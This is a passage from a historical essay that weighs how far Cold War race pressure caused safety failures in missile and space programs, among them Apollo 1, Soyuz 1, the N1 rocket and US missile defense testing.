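The deadliest accident in the American ICBM program happened at a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, on 9 August 1965. The Titan II used storable propellants similar to the R-16's and had been on alert since 1963. Contractors were modifying the silo with the missile still inside, fully fueled but without its warhead. A fire filled the silo with smoke and killed 53 of the 55 workers, most by suffocation, but the missile did not explode.

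Air Force investigators concluded that a welder had accidentally damaged a high-pressure hydraulic line and that the fluid had caught fire. They did not blame haste. By then the United States had more than 800 ICBMs and a large lead over the Soviet Union, so fear of falling behind probably did not cause the accident. Concurrency may have contributed indirectly, because the Air Force was still improving silos already in service. The Air Force let dozens of people work around a fueled missile, much as the Soviets had at Tyuratam, and this was a failure of safety practice even without a deadline.

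### The missile gap

The "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s did not exist. In 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. The actual number was four. Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of early missiles. The Army and Navy disagreed with the high estimates at the time, but officials sidelined their views, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

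The article calls such episodes "mistaken sprints", in which a country hurries to beat a rival that is not sprinting. It argues that this one brought forward the age of ICBMs, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The argument is stronger for the late 1950s than for the start of the program, because President Eisenhower had made the Atlas a top national priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap. The Soviet Union was also ahead for a time. It successfully flew an ICBM in August 1957, and the Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958. But the Americans greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviets were building.

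Khrushchev's boasts helped create the mistaken belief in a missile gap. They frightened Americans into building faster and increased the pressure on Soviet designers to produce the missiles he claimed to have. False information about a race can therefore endanger people on both sides. It is harder to show that the missile gap scare caused any particular American accident. The Air Force had adopted concurrency before the scare and might have kept using it even with better intelligence, though perhaps for fewer missiles and at a slower pace.

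### Missile defense and the "rush to failure"

Decades later, the United States used concurrency again to build a defense against long-range missiles. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that has to collide with an incoming warhead in space. The rival this time was mainly North Korea, which the United States feared would have missiles able to reach American cities before the defense was ready.

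In 1998 a panel of experts led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, warned the Pentagon that its missile defense programs were in a "rush to failure". It especially criticized the Army's THAAD interceptor, designed to stop shorter-range missiles, which by then had missed its target in all four attempts. The panel traced these failures mostly to poor workmanship and too little ground testing, rather than to the difficulty of hitting one missile with another. Managers were in such a hurry to field an early version that they flew interceptors that were not ready.

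THAAD missed twice more before it hit its target twice in 1999. The Army then dropped its plan to field the early version and spent several years redesigning the interceptor. In more than a decade of flight tests beginning in 2005, THAAD hit every target it engaged. This record fits the panel's diagnosis, but one program isn't enough to show that slowing down caused the improvement, especially since the technology also improved in the meantime.

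The defense against long-range missiles took the opposite course. In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted missile defense from many of the Pentagon's usual rules for developing weapons, which removed some of the normal checks before fielding. That December, an interceptor missed in a test because its kill vehicle failed to separate from the rocket. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the first interceptors would be in place in 2004. The military put them in silos in Alaska in July 2004, before their combination of rocket and kill vehicle had ever hit a target. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors never left their silos.

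From 1999 to the end of 2023, the system hit its target in 12 of 20 attempts. All were planned tests, and crews usually knew roughly when the target would come. The results also show a drawback of concurrency, or fielding equipment while still developing it. The Missile Defense Agency began installing a newer kill vehicle before it had intercepted anything. The vehicle then missed in both of its 2010 tests and did not hit a target until 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that proving and repairing the newer version would cost more than $1 billion, several times the original estimate. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled a planned replacement because of design problems.

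Defenders of the 2004 decision argue that a weak defense was better than none. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, and nobody in 2002 could be sure how soon it would have an ICBM. They add that engineers learn things in the field that they can't learn in a laboratory, and that commanders could improve the interceptors in stages. Unlike an R-16 that explodes, a missile defense that fails is dangerous mainly because leaders may rely on it too much.

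North Korea did not test an ICBM until 2017, so the United States would have had time to test its interceptors before building the system, although its leaders could not have known this in 2002. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in place, which a slower program might not have managed.

Defenders also point out that the military would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each had a 60% chance of hitting, about the rate in tests, and their failures were independent, all four would miss less than 3% of the time when four were fired. But interceptors built to the same design can share the same fault, and then firing more of them helps much less. The usual way to find such a fault is to test the design before building dozens of copies.

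## Did the race to the Moon cause the Apollo 1 fire?

On the evening of 27 January 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee inside their spacecraft during a practice countdown at Cape Kennedy, Florida. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight 25 days later. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy had proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, so Apollo's deadline plainly came from a race. Whether the deadline caused the fire is much less clear.

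### A test that nobody considered dangerous

The practice countdown was a "plugs-out" test, in which the spacecraft had to run on its own power, as it would after launch. The rocket carried no fuel. The crew climbed in at about 1 p.m., and technicians sealed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen. Faults in the communications system kept delaying the countdown. At 6:31 p.m. one of the astronauts reported a fire.

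According to the *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* of the Apollo 204 Review Board, named for the mission's original designation, the cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above normal air pressure at sea level. That was more than five times as much oxygen as it would have held if filled with air. In space the pressure would have been only 5 psi. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, NASA's chronology of the program, reports that the Velcro, netting and foam in the cabin burned about twice as fast at 16.7 psi as at 5 psi, the pressure for which NASA had evaluated them. NASA also had stricter flammability rules than North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, but had not written them into the contract.

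The Board never identified what started the fire. It thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin, where power wiring ran close to the equipment that supplied the crew with oxygen. The Board found poor design and workmanship in the wiring. The spacecraft's coolant, which had leaked several times, could both corrode wires and burn.

The crew had almost no chance of getting out. The inner hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure of the heated oxygen held it shut, and an excess of a quarter of a psi was enough. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and the Apollo 204 Review Board estimated that the air inside was deadly about ten seconds later. Rescuers needed around five minutes to open all three hatches. An explosive hatch would have been faster, but *Tragedy and Recovery*, a chapter of NASA's official history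 of the spacecraft, explains that NASA had stopped using them after one blew off Grissom's Mercury capsule too early in 1961.

NASA did not classify the test as hazardous. It normally reserved that label for tests involving fueled rockets, certain dangerous propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber (a sealed room that imitates the thin air of space), and this test involved none of them. The space center's safety office had reviewed the same kind of test for an earlier, uncrewed spacecraft and judged it safe, so North American did not submit the new version for approval.

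The test became more dangerous on 31 October 1966, when its planners decided to run it with the astronauts on board, the hatch closed and the cabin full of oxygen. They did this to make it as much like a real launch as possible. Racing programs are usually said to cut tests, but NASA made this one more thorough. The failure was that nobody reconsidered the danger after the change.

### How much the paperwork mattered

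Some of the unfinished work and late paperwork before the fire had little to do with the deaths, although accounts often cite both as signs of haste. The figures they cite are accurate.

When North American delivered the spacecraft in August 1966, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, which are instructions to change or inspect the hardware. It issued another 623 after delivery. On the day of the fire, 80 orders remained open, including 20 for work that NASA had scheduled for after that day's test. At least one uncompleted order could have affected the fire. It was issued a week earlier and called for staff to inspect foam in the cabin and coat silicone rubber to meet flammability requirements.

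The team received new versions of 209 of the 275 pages in the test procedure at 5:30 p.m. on the day before the test. Fewer than a quarter of the lines had changed, and only about 1% of the changes corrected technical errors. Four more pages arrived on the morning of the test, two hours after it had begun. The Board concluded that the late revision had kept staff from learning the procedure properly, but had not contributed to the fire. Managers also started the test on a spoken agreement, without completing and signing the required list of problems to resolve first.

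The loose items in the cabin probably mattered more. They included plastic bags, nylon covers, paper checklists and two foam pads, none of which would have flown. Quality inspectors had no record of several of them, and no flammability rules covered items brought in for the test. The Board's materials panel thought this lack of control could have contributed to the fire. The pads were meant to protect equipment during an escape drill the astronauts had asked to do at the end of the test.

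No fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by, and the first firefighters took about eight or nine minutes to arrive. This was a serious failure of safety practice, but it probably did not cause the crew's deaths. The fire spread so quickly that the Board's emergency panel doubted whether any preparation could have prevented injury to the crew before they got out. Better preparation might have helped if it had led someone to ask what would happen in a cabin fire.

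North American had also begun manufacturing the spacecraft before its critical design review, which engineers were supposed to hold before releasing drawings to the factory. NASA's record of the spacecraft's history describes the review as a combined preliminary and critical review. This concurrency gave reviewers less opportunity to change the design cheaply. A later NASA review certified the design as flightworthy in October 1966, subject to a list of open items, and another closed most of those items in December. But reviewers concentrated on whether the spacecraft was fit to fly and did not recognize the danger on the pad.

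### Phillips and Baron

A little over a year before the fire, General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a team that spent two weeks examining North American's work. The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the first spacecraft meant for a crew was more than a year late, even though NASA had repeatedly relaxed the schedule. NASA's inspectors were finding many faults that the company's own had missed. Phillips also worried that delays and compromises in ground testing would leave NASA without fully qualified spacecraft.

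Phillips wanted North American to finish its hardware in the factory instead of shipping it with thousands of hours of work left. He also called for tighter inspections, an up-to-date list of unsolved problems, and more authority for the managers of each project. His team thought the company could do the job better with fewer people. The team gave North American until the end of January 1966 to respond and planned to return in March.

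The review was a warning about quality, but its purpose was largely to get the program back on schedule. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wrote in a separate letter to North American's president that his only purpose was "to carry out the Apollo Program on schedule and within planned costs".

NASA officials later testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire, though they had an interest in saying so (Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations*, 1968). The Phillips review's main findings did not concern fire, but Phillips had objected to unfinished hardware and weak inspection, and eight months later North American delivered Grissom's spacecraft with both problems. The Board also listed poor workmanship and quality control among the conditions that made the spacecraft hazardous. The review probably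 could not have predicted the fire, but acting on it more fully might have made one less likely.

Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American Aviation at Cape Kennedy, had many of the same concerns. In *An Apollo Report*, he complained of poor workmanship, dirty work areas and unsafe practices, and argued that keeping to a schedule did not justify putting the astronauts at risk. He said most of his complaints had never got past his immediate supervisor.

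*Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, describes how NASA and North American responded to Baron's complaints. In December 1966, while in the hospital, Baron told his roommate, a technical writer at the space center, about them. The roommate went to NASA's quality office, and that evening a senior manager arranged for an investigator to interview Baron. NASA decided that the complaints mainly concerned North American and asked the company to look into them. Company officials arranged to talk to Baron the next day. On 5 January they announced his dismissal, after he had leaked his findings to reporters. Baron gave NASA's investigator a 57-page report on 24 January, and a copy reached the senior manager two days later, the day before the fire.

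Some of Baron's information was hearsay, and a colleague he named as a source on the cause of the fire denied knowing anything about it. *Moonport* concludes that none of the faults he reported was serious enough to cause a disaster. But North American's head of quality control told a reporter that most of the faults were real, and company officials later accepted that Baron was about half right, according to the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight's *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967). The Board also confirmed one of his more specific claims, that the cabin contained uncertified equipment.

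To its credit, NASA heard Baron out quickly. But it sent his complaints back to North American, the company he was complaining about, which then fired him. Even if the company had good reason to object to the leaks, other inspectors could easily have concluded it was safer to keep quiet.

Other people had warned about fire itself, and their warnings are better evidence against NASA than Baron's because they concerned the danger that killed the crew. According to *Moonport*, Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher working for NASA, wrote in 1964 that most synthetic materials would burn violently in pure oxygen. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric told Joseph Shea, the spacecraft program manager, that a fire on the ground was likely enough to worry about. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director complained that hazardous materials were harder to keep out of Apollo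 than out of earlier spacecraft.

### The deadline or past success?

The case for blaming the deadline rests on the state of the spacecraft. North American was behind schedule, NASA was pressing it to catch up, and it delivered the spacecraft with a lot of work left to do. The head of the space center's safety office also told investigators that contractors often submitted Apollo test procedures late. The rules gave the office at least 30 days to review them, but it sometimes got as little as two. These are signs of schedule pressure, though the late submissions could not have affected the plugs-out test, because nobody sent the office the procedure for that test.

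Some of the pressure came from money. Mueller argued that a slower program would cost more, because NASA would have to pay its huge workforce for longer. NASA's administrator, James Webb, expected funding to peak in 1965 or 1966, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. A program with no rival could have faced the same pressure, although Congress would probably not have funded Apollo on that scale without the race.

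The other explanation is that NASA's managers stopped fearing a fire because the agency had used pure oxygen so often without one, including in every crewed Mercury and Gemini flight. Grissom's spacecraft had spent more than six hours filled with high-pressure oxygen in an altitude chamber, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. Those tests counted as hazardous because they took place in the chamber. The test on the pad did not count as hazardous, although the fire hazard in the cabin was much the same.

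The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) favors this explanation. NASA officials told the committee they thought they had removed every possible source of ignition. The committee concluded that a long run of successes had led to "overconfidence and complacency". The Board, more gently, found that the Apollo team had been so devoted to the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected more ordinary questions of crew safety. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Board, rejected the word "overconfidence" and called the cause an oversight. He said nobody had seriously considered the danger of a fire on the ground, but Paige had raised it with Shea.

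Neither body named the end-of-decade deadline as a cause. The Board's silence is weak evidence that the deadline played no part. All of its final members worked for the government, most of them for NASA, and members of Congress criticized it for not asking whether weak management had allowed the danger to develop, as *Moonport* reports. Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson (1979) argue in *Chariots for Apollo* that schedules were "not the whole story", but their evidence, that Grissom thought space exploration was worth risking lives for, does not explain why NASA overlooked this particular risk.

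Four days after the Apollo 1 fire, another fire killed two airmen who were drawing blood from rabbits in an oxygen-filled chamber at an Air Force base in Texas. They were not trying to meet a launch date, so people could evidently underestimate the danger of pure oxygen without Apollo's deadline.

NASA also had safety reasons for choosing pure oxygen. Adding nitrogen would have required heavier, more complicated equipment that could fail in new ways. With nitrogen in the cabin, a sudden loss of pressure could also have given the crew the bends. Shea's team studied the choice in 1965 and concluded that pure oxygen was safer overall, but it mostly considered fires in space.

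The evidence therefore suggests that NASA treated the test as safe mainly because of past success. This resembles normalization of deviance, although NASA had approved the oxygen system as a design and did not consider it a fault. Schedule pressure probably made the fire more likely by contributing to poor workmanship and weak control of what went into the cabin. With an extra year, North American might have delivered a better spacecraft, but NASA would probably still have filled it with high-pressure oxygen and sealed the crew inside.

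### Fewer test flights

The race had a clearer effect on the Saturn V, the rocket that would take astronauts to the Moon. Wernher von Braun's engineers had planned to test it one stage at a time, starting with a working first stage under dummy upper stages and adding the second and third stages on later flights. They had tested the earlier Saturn I rocket this way, and its first four flights carried no working upper stages.

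When Mueller joined NASA in 1963, two of its engineers estimated that the existing plan had about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. The race had set that deadline, and to meet it Mueller switched the Saturn V to all-up testing. The rocket would fly with all its stages live from the first launch, as the Air Force had done with the Minuteman missile.

Mueller also had engineering arguments. A rocket with dummy stages differs from the one astronauts will ride, so engineers would have to repeat much of the testing later. If the first stage worked, they would have missed a chance to test the real upper stages. Using dummies would save hardware if the first stage failed, but engineers would learn no more from the flight. All-up testing reduced the number of flights, but engineers still fired each stage on the ground first.

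The first Saturn V, on the uncrewed Apollo 4 mission, flew almost perfectly in November 1967. NASA had postponed the launch for months to repair the rocket and spacecraft, so managers were willing to miss dates even under the new plan. On the second flight, Apollo 6, in April 1968, the first stage shook violently, two of the second stage's five engines stopped early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit.

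Engineers traced one of the engine failures to a small fuel line that had broken from vibration. In ground tests, frozen air on the line had damped the vibration and hidden the fault. The engineers redesigned the line and found a way to reduce the shaking, but NASA did not test the repairs on another uncrewed flight before launching the crew of Apollo 8 on the third Saturn V.

All ten crews that rode a Saturn V reached space safely. This is good evidence that the rocket was sound, but it does not prove that two test flights were enough, since the engineers may have been lucky. Von Braun doubted all-up testing at first but later credited it with making a landing in 1969 possible.

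### Twenty months without a crew

After the fire, NASA did not fly astronauts again until October 1968. The Board recommended keeping the goal of a landing by the end of 1969 but wanted safety to take priority over the date. *Moonport* reports that the Board asked for a hatch that would open in two or three seconds instead of a minute and a half.

NASA redesigned the hatch to open outward quickly and replaced much of the flammable material in the cabin. It protected wiring and plumbing better and began training pad crews for emergencies. It also classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and created a flight safety office independent of the program's managers, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations of the Apollo 204 Review* (1968). After burning full-scale models of the cabin, NASA decided to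 launch with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen, then switch to pure oxygen at low pressure in space. George Low replaced Shea as spacecraft manager, and North American replaced the head of its space division.

NASA made these changes while it still believed it was in a race. The Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut on Soyuz 1 in April 1967, but its lunar program continued. Race pressure evidently did not rule out a long safety halt. However, the halt set the program back less than it seemed to, because the Saturn V and the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, were not ready either. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that the delay gave both time to catch up. NASA might have found it harder to stop for so long if only the spacecraft had been holding up a landing.

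### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968 the lunar module was late again. NASA had planned to test it with a crew in Earth orbit on Apollo 8, and waiting for it could have made the program miss its deadline. Low proposed sending the main spacecraft to the Moon that December without the lunar module. American officials had reports that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon, which made the idea more attractive, but Low's main concern was the lunar module's delay.

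NASA spent about three months examining the proposal. Its engineers checked whether the navigation, software and rocket repairs would be ready, and managers made the flight depend on the success of Apollo 7, the first crewed test of the redesigned spacecraft. Apollo 7 spent 11 days in Earth orbit in October and fired its main engine eight times without trouble. Senior managers then reviewed the plan again with the contractors, and NASA's acting administrator, Thomas Paine, approved it on 11 November.

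Phillips, who recommended the flight, put the risks in writing. One crewed flight might not have revealed every weakness in the new spacecraft, and the crew would depend on a single engine to get home from lunar orbit. NASA reduced the danger by choosing a path that would swing the spacecraft around the Moon and back toward Earth if the engine failed on the way there, but the astronauts had no backup for the engine once they entered orbit.

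Deadline pressure from the race probably led NASA to accept more risk on Apollo 8 than it otherwise would have. The reviews were still effective, because managers identified the main dangers, set a condition that the program could have failed to meet, and could still choose a safer mission until November. In contrast, the planners of Apollo 1's plugs-out test had not recognized that the test was risky.

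Apollo 8 orbited the Moon ten times and returned safely on 27 December 1968. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and its crew survived by using the lunar module's engine, power and oxygen. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion on the way to the Moon would have killed its crew.

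## How did the Soviet space program test under the same pressure?

In the Moon race, the Soviet program had less money than NASA and no single agency in charge. Design bureaus competed for projects, and the Military-Industrial Commission supervised them for the government. A State Commission decided on each launch, as one had for the R-16 missile. Sergei Korolev's bureau built the crewed spacecraft, and Vasily Mishin took over the bureau after Korolev died in January 1966.

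*Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) gives a first-hand account of many of the bureau's internal arguments. As one of Korolev's deputies, Chertok was responsible for some of the equipment that failed, and he reconstructed at least one important conversation from memory. Asif Siddiqi, who edited the memoirs in English and wrote *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), NASA's history of the Soviet program, has compared such recollections with diaries and recordings from the time.

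### Three men in a one-man capsule

Voskhod 1, the first spacecraft to carry more than one person, took three men into orbit on 12 October 1964. NASA was preparing the two-seat Gemini, which first flew with a crew in March 1965. Korolev had no larger spacecraft ready, so his engineers put three seats into a version of Vostok, the capsule that had carried single cosmonauts since 1961.

A Vostok pilot had an ejection seat for escaping a failing rocket and for landing separately from the capsule. The capsule had no room for three ejection seats or for three men in pressure suits, so Vladimir Komarov and his two crewmates flew in ordinary clothes, with no way to escape if the rocket failed on the pad or early in the ascent. They landed inside the capsule, which had a small rocket to soften the impact. The bureau had flown the new version without a crew only once, six days before their flight.

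In this case the race clearly created the danger, because beating Gemini was the main reason for putting three people in the capsule. The engineers knew what protection they were removing. Korolev took another risk in March 1965 by launching Voskhod 2, on which Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, a month after the uncrewed test for that mission had blown up in orbit.

Both crews came home safely. Soyuz crews also flew without pressure suits, and in June 1971 three cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 when their capsule lost its air during the return to Earth. The practice had outlasted its original purpose, since the Americans had won the Moon race two years earlier.

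### Sending a crew after three failures

Soyuz was a new and much more complicated spacecraft, and its three uncrewed tests all went badly. In November 1966 the first spacecraft could not point itself correctly for its return and blew up. In December an emergency system on the second went off by mistake on the pad, and the rocket exploded. In February 1967 a hole burned through the third spacecraft's heat shield, and a recovery team found the craft at the bottom of a lake.

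Mishin's bureau planned a crewed mission instead of the obvious next step, another uncrewed flight. Komarov would take off alone in Soyuz 1, three more cosmonauts would follow in Soyuz 2 a day later, and two of them would cross to Komarov's spacecraft after the two had docked. According to Siddiqi's *Fifty years later* (The Space Review, 2017), Mishin asked each organization whether its system was ready for a crew, and most said yes. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that engineers had not tested the improved heat shield enough. At least two others, a senior official at the main space research institute and a deputy chief of the launch site, objected at different stages, but the majority outvoted all three.

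Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, told the Military-Industrial Commission on 25 March that he had full confidence in the flight. Three weeks later he wrote in his diary that he was not confident it would succeed, but saw no strong enough reason to object. The day before he wrote this, technical managers had told the State Commission about at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft, but its members still agreed to start fueling.

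Race pressure was strong. The Soviet Union had not flown anyone for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini crews and practiced docking. Soviet leaders also wanted a success by May Day, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Mishin later complained that officials were always shouting at his staff to hurry. He denied that this had affected the decision to launch, but such an effect would have been hard for anyone in his position to admit.

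The bureau had launched, or tried to launch, its three test vehicles within about ten weeks. A fourth test would probably have taken another month or two, leaving time for a crewed flight before the Revolution's anniversary in November. Fear of the Americans explains why Soviet leaders wanted a crewed flight in 1967, but May Day seems to better explain the choice of April.

### The parachute that would not come out

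Komarov reached orbit early on 23 April, but one of the two solar panels on Soyuz 1 failed to open. One sensor for pointing the spacecraft had fogged up, and exhaust from the steering jets interfered with another. Without enough power or reliable steering, the spacecraft could not dock, so managers canceled the launch of Soyuz 2 and told Komarov to come home.

Komarov got the capsule back into the atmosphere, but the small parachute meant to pull out the main one could not free it from its container. The backup parachute opened underneath the small one, which was still attached, and the two tangled. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometers per hour, killing Komarov.

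A government inquiry concluded that the air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container inward and jammed the main parachute. None of the three uncrewed attempts could have revealed this. The first spacecraft blew up before reentry, the second never flew, and on the third the hole in the heat shield let the pressure equalize. The investigators attributed the parachute system's success in at least four drop tests to chance.

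Chertok gives another explanation that circulated among the engineers. The factory baked each capsule to harden its heat-resistant coating. According to Chertok, technicians baked the capsules for Soyuz 1 and Soyuz 2 without covers on their parachute containers, which left the inside of the containers rough and sticky with resin. Some factory workers angrily denied this, and for years Mishin believed that someone had packed the parachute badly. The baking error would explain why the drop tests had gone well, but nobody has settled the question.

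Soyuz 2 probably had the same defect, whether the official explanation or Chertok's is correct. If Komarov's solar panel had opened, the mission might have killed all four cosmonauts. None of the people who objected to the launch had thought of the parachutes, so acting on their specific complaints might not have prevented the accident. A full uncrewed flight with one of those capsules would have had a good chance of preventing it, because it would have tested the parachute too.

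The inquiry recommended a wider, conical parachute container with polished walls. The bureau then flew several more uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft before launching another cosmonaut in October 1968. NASA had also stopped crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire, so both sides spent much of this period making repairs.

### The story of the 203 faults

Popular accounts of Soyuz 1 often claim that officials suppressed a warning. As IFLScience retells it, Yuri Gagarin and senior technicians inspected the spacecraft, found 203 structural faults and described them in a ten-page memo that nobody dared to take to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. In many versions, Komarov expects to die but flies anyway, because Gagarin, his backup, would otherwise take his place.

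The story comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. It spread widely in 2011 after the journalist Robert Krulwich repeated it on NPR's website. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that the book's new claims all depend on one man, Venyamin Russayev. He was supposedly a former KGB officer and a friend of Gagarin, but historians did not know who he was. According to Gizmodo, Krulwich later learned that Doran and Bizony may never have met Russayev.

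Other parts of the story conflict with better evidence. The plan for the docking mission dated from 1965, which conflicts with the claim that Brezhnev ordered it as a spectacle. Recordings from orbit show Komarov working calmly through the faults, contrary to the story that he screamed in rage as he fell. Nobody could have heard him at the end, because his main radio antennas for the descent were on the parachute lines and no station was in range of his other antenna.

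A memo could have existed and been lost, but the documented history is troubling without it. Managers discussed 101 faults at an official meeting, and several people objected openly. A secret channel to Brezhnev would not necessarily have helped, because the people who could have stopped the launch already knew the spacecraft had serious problems.

### A Moon rocket without a test stand

The Soviet Union launched the N1, its equivalent of the Saturn V, four times between 1969 and 1972, and every launch failed during the first stage's flight. Nobody had ever fired all 30 of that stage's engines together on the ground.

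Leonid Voskresensky, the deputy in charge of testing, wanted a stand where engineers could do this. He estimated that it would cost about 100 million rubles and take three or four years to build, so no tests could begin before 1968. In August 1964 the government had ordered a Moon landing in 1967 or 1968. Korolev refused to build the stand, and Voskresensky threatened to have nothing more to do with the N1. When Chertok raised the subject that December, Korolev replied, "We can't pose that question now, we don't have the right to."

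Korolev's reasons for not building a stand to test the complete first stage included time and money. The Defense Ministry had almost stopped paying for construction at the launch site, and the government was searching for billions of rubles for agriculture. Officials had advised the bureau to understate the cost of the Moon program to avoid frightening the leadership. Asking for an expensive stand could have put the whole rocket project at risk. NASA was in the same race and tested the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground, so the race alone doesn't explain the Soviet decision.

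Rivalry among the designers made matters worse. Valentin Glushko, the country's most experienced designer of large rocket engines, wanted the N1 to burn toxic propellants like those of the R-16. Korolev chose kerosene and liquid oxygen and turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. At a meeting in June 1964, Glushko questioned the reliability of Kuznetsov's engines. Kuznetsov said he would be grateful for Glushko's advice and the use of his test equipment, but Glushko did not answer. Two other bureaus were promoting their own giant rockets.

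Kuznetsov's early engines could not be reused after a test firing. The factory therefore fired two from each batch of six and, if both worked, accepted the other four without firing them. These tests could reveal a fault common to the whole batch but not a defect in one of the unfired engines. The rocket had 42 engines across its three stages. If each had a 2% chance of failing, there was about a 57% chance that at least one would fail on a given flight.

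Chertok's department built a system that monitored the engines and shut down any that seemed about to explode, along with the engine opposite, to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket could lose four first-stage engines and still reach orbit.

The program also practiced concurrency. Factories built the N1 while laboratories were still testing its structure, and one main load-bearing assembly needed ten rounds of tests before it passed. Factories equipped the flight rockets before the test rigs, so engineers took the first rocket to the pad and used it to check the electrical systems. At a meeting before its launch, the commander of the range, General Alexander Kurushin, objected that too many faults remained. During a break, Mishin and the minister in charge lobbied Kurushin's superior, and Kurushin gave way after they promised to fix everything before launch.

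The first N1 flew on 21 February 1969. Vibration broke two small pipes, and leaking fuel and hot gas started a fire. The fire damaged electrical cables, which sent false signals to the monitoring system, and 69 seconds into the flight the system shut down every engine still running. Chertok calls this the logical result of saving money on the test stand. He had a reason to blame the stand, since his own system had shut down the engines, but a full ground firing can reveal problems like broken pipes and fires.

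In May, Vladimir Barmin, who designed the launch pads, warned that the same thing could happen at a much lower altitude. He proposed blocking the system from shutting down any engines for the first 15 to 20 seconds, so that a damaged rocket would clear the pad. His colleagues persuaded him not to mention this at the next day's State Commission meeting and promised to work on it, but they did not have time before the next launch. On 3 July an engine exploded just after liftoff, the system shut down nearly all the others, and the N1 fell back and destroyed the pad. Barmin's change might have saved the pad. Before the third launch the engineers blocked shutdowns for the first 50 seconds, and that rocket crashed away from the pad.

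The third N1 rolled out of control in June 1971 because its exhaust interacted with the surrounding air in a way the designers had not predicted. A ground test would probably not have revealed this, since the test stand holds the stage still. The fourth flew for 107 seconds in November 1972 and broke up shortly before its first stage would have finished burning. Engineers traced that failure to a pressure surge after a planned shutdown of the six central engines, and a ground test could have reproduced that surge.

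Race pressure probably contributed to Korolev's decision in 1964 not to build the test stand, when three or four years seemed too long to wait. But it cannot explain why his successors still went ahead with the third launch without one, after Apollo 11 had landed and they had lost the race. By then they had already built several rockets and a launch complex, and money was still short.

### Keeping crews off Zond

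A separate Soviet program, flown under the name Zond, aimed to send two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. The government had wanted this done in the first half of 1967. By November 1968 the program had launched eight uncrewed spacecraft, three of which failed to reach orbit. Zond 5 had gone around the Moon and returned that September, but it came down in the Indian Ocean after a harsher descent than planned.

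Zond 6 followed on 10 November. It rounded the Moon, steered through the atmosphere as planned and came down 16 kilometers from its launch site. But a faulty hatch seal had let nearly all the air out of the cabin. The low pressure caused an electrical fault in an altimeter, which made the spacecraft drop its parachute at 5,300 meters and crash. Either the loss of air or the crash would have killed a crew.

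The Moon was in a suitable position for another attempt in early December, about two weeks before Apollo 8. A crewed flight then could have made Soviet cosmonauts the first people to fly around the Moon, but the program did not launch one. Leonov, who was training for the mission, later criticized Mishin for being too cautious.

The State Commission for these flights, under Georgy Tyulin, met on 27 December, as Apollo 8 was returning, and ordered another uncrewed flight for 20 January. On 30 December the head of the Military-Industrial Commission said that faults in the rocket and the spacecraft still ruled out a decision to send a crew. In practice, an uncrewed spacecraft first had to complete the whole trip without a failure that would have killed a crew. Soyuz had not met that standard before Komarov flew. Zond did not meet it in January either, because the rocket failed after 501 seconds,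 though the escape system saved the capsule.

Mishin's bureau was responsible for both spacecraft, and it faced at least as much competition from the Americans in late 1968 as in early 1967. Komarov's death most likely prompted the change, although Chertok does not say so directly. The decision not to fly in early December is the best evidence that safety came first, because the Soviet Union still had a chance to win. After Apollo 8, it had much less to lose by being cautious. At Tyulin's meeting, one general asked why they should launch even an uncrewed Zond, since another failure would look bad beside the American success. Officials also agreed to tell the press that the country preferred robots and would not risk lives for a political sensation.

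In August 1969, Zond 7 flew around the Moon and returned safely to Earth. Apollo 11 had landed on the Moon the month before, and the Soviet Union never sent a crew on a Zond.

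## What did the race for the hydrogen bomb do to reactor safety?

By the end of 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, while Britain was still trying to build one. Two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, made plutonium and other bomb materials. The reactors were known as piles, and in October 1957 one of them caught fire. The accident ranks at level 5 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear accidents (Hampshire, 2025, *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*).

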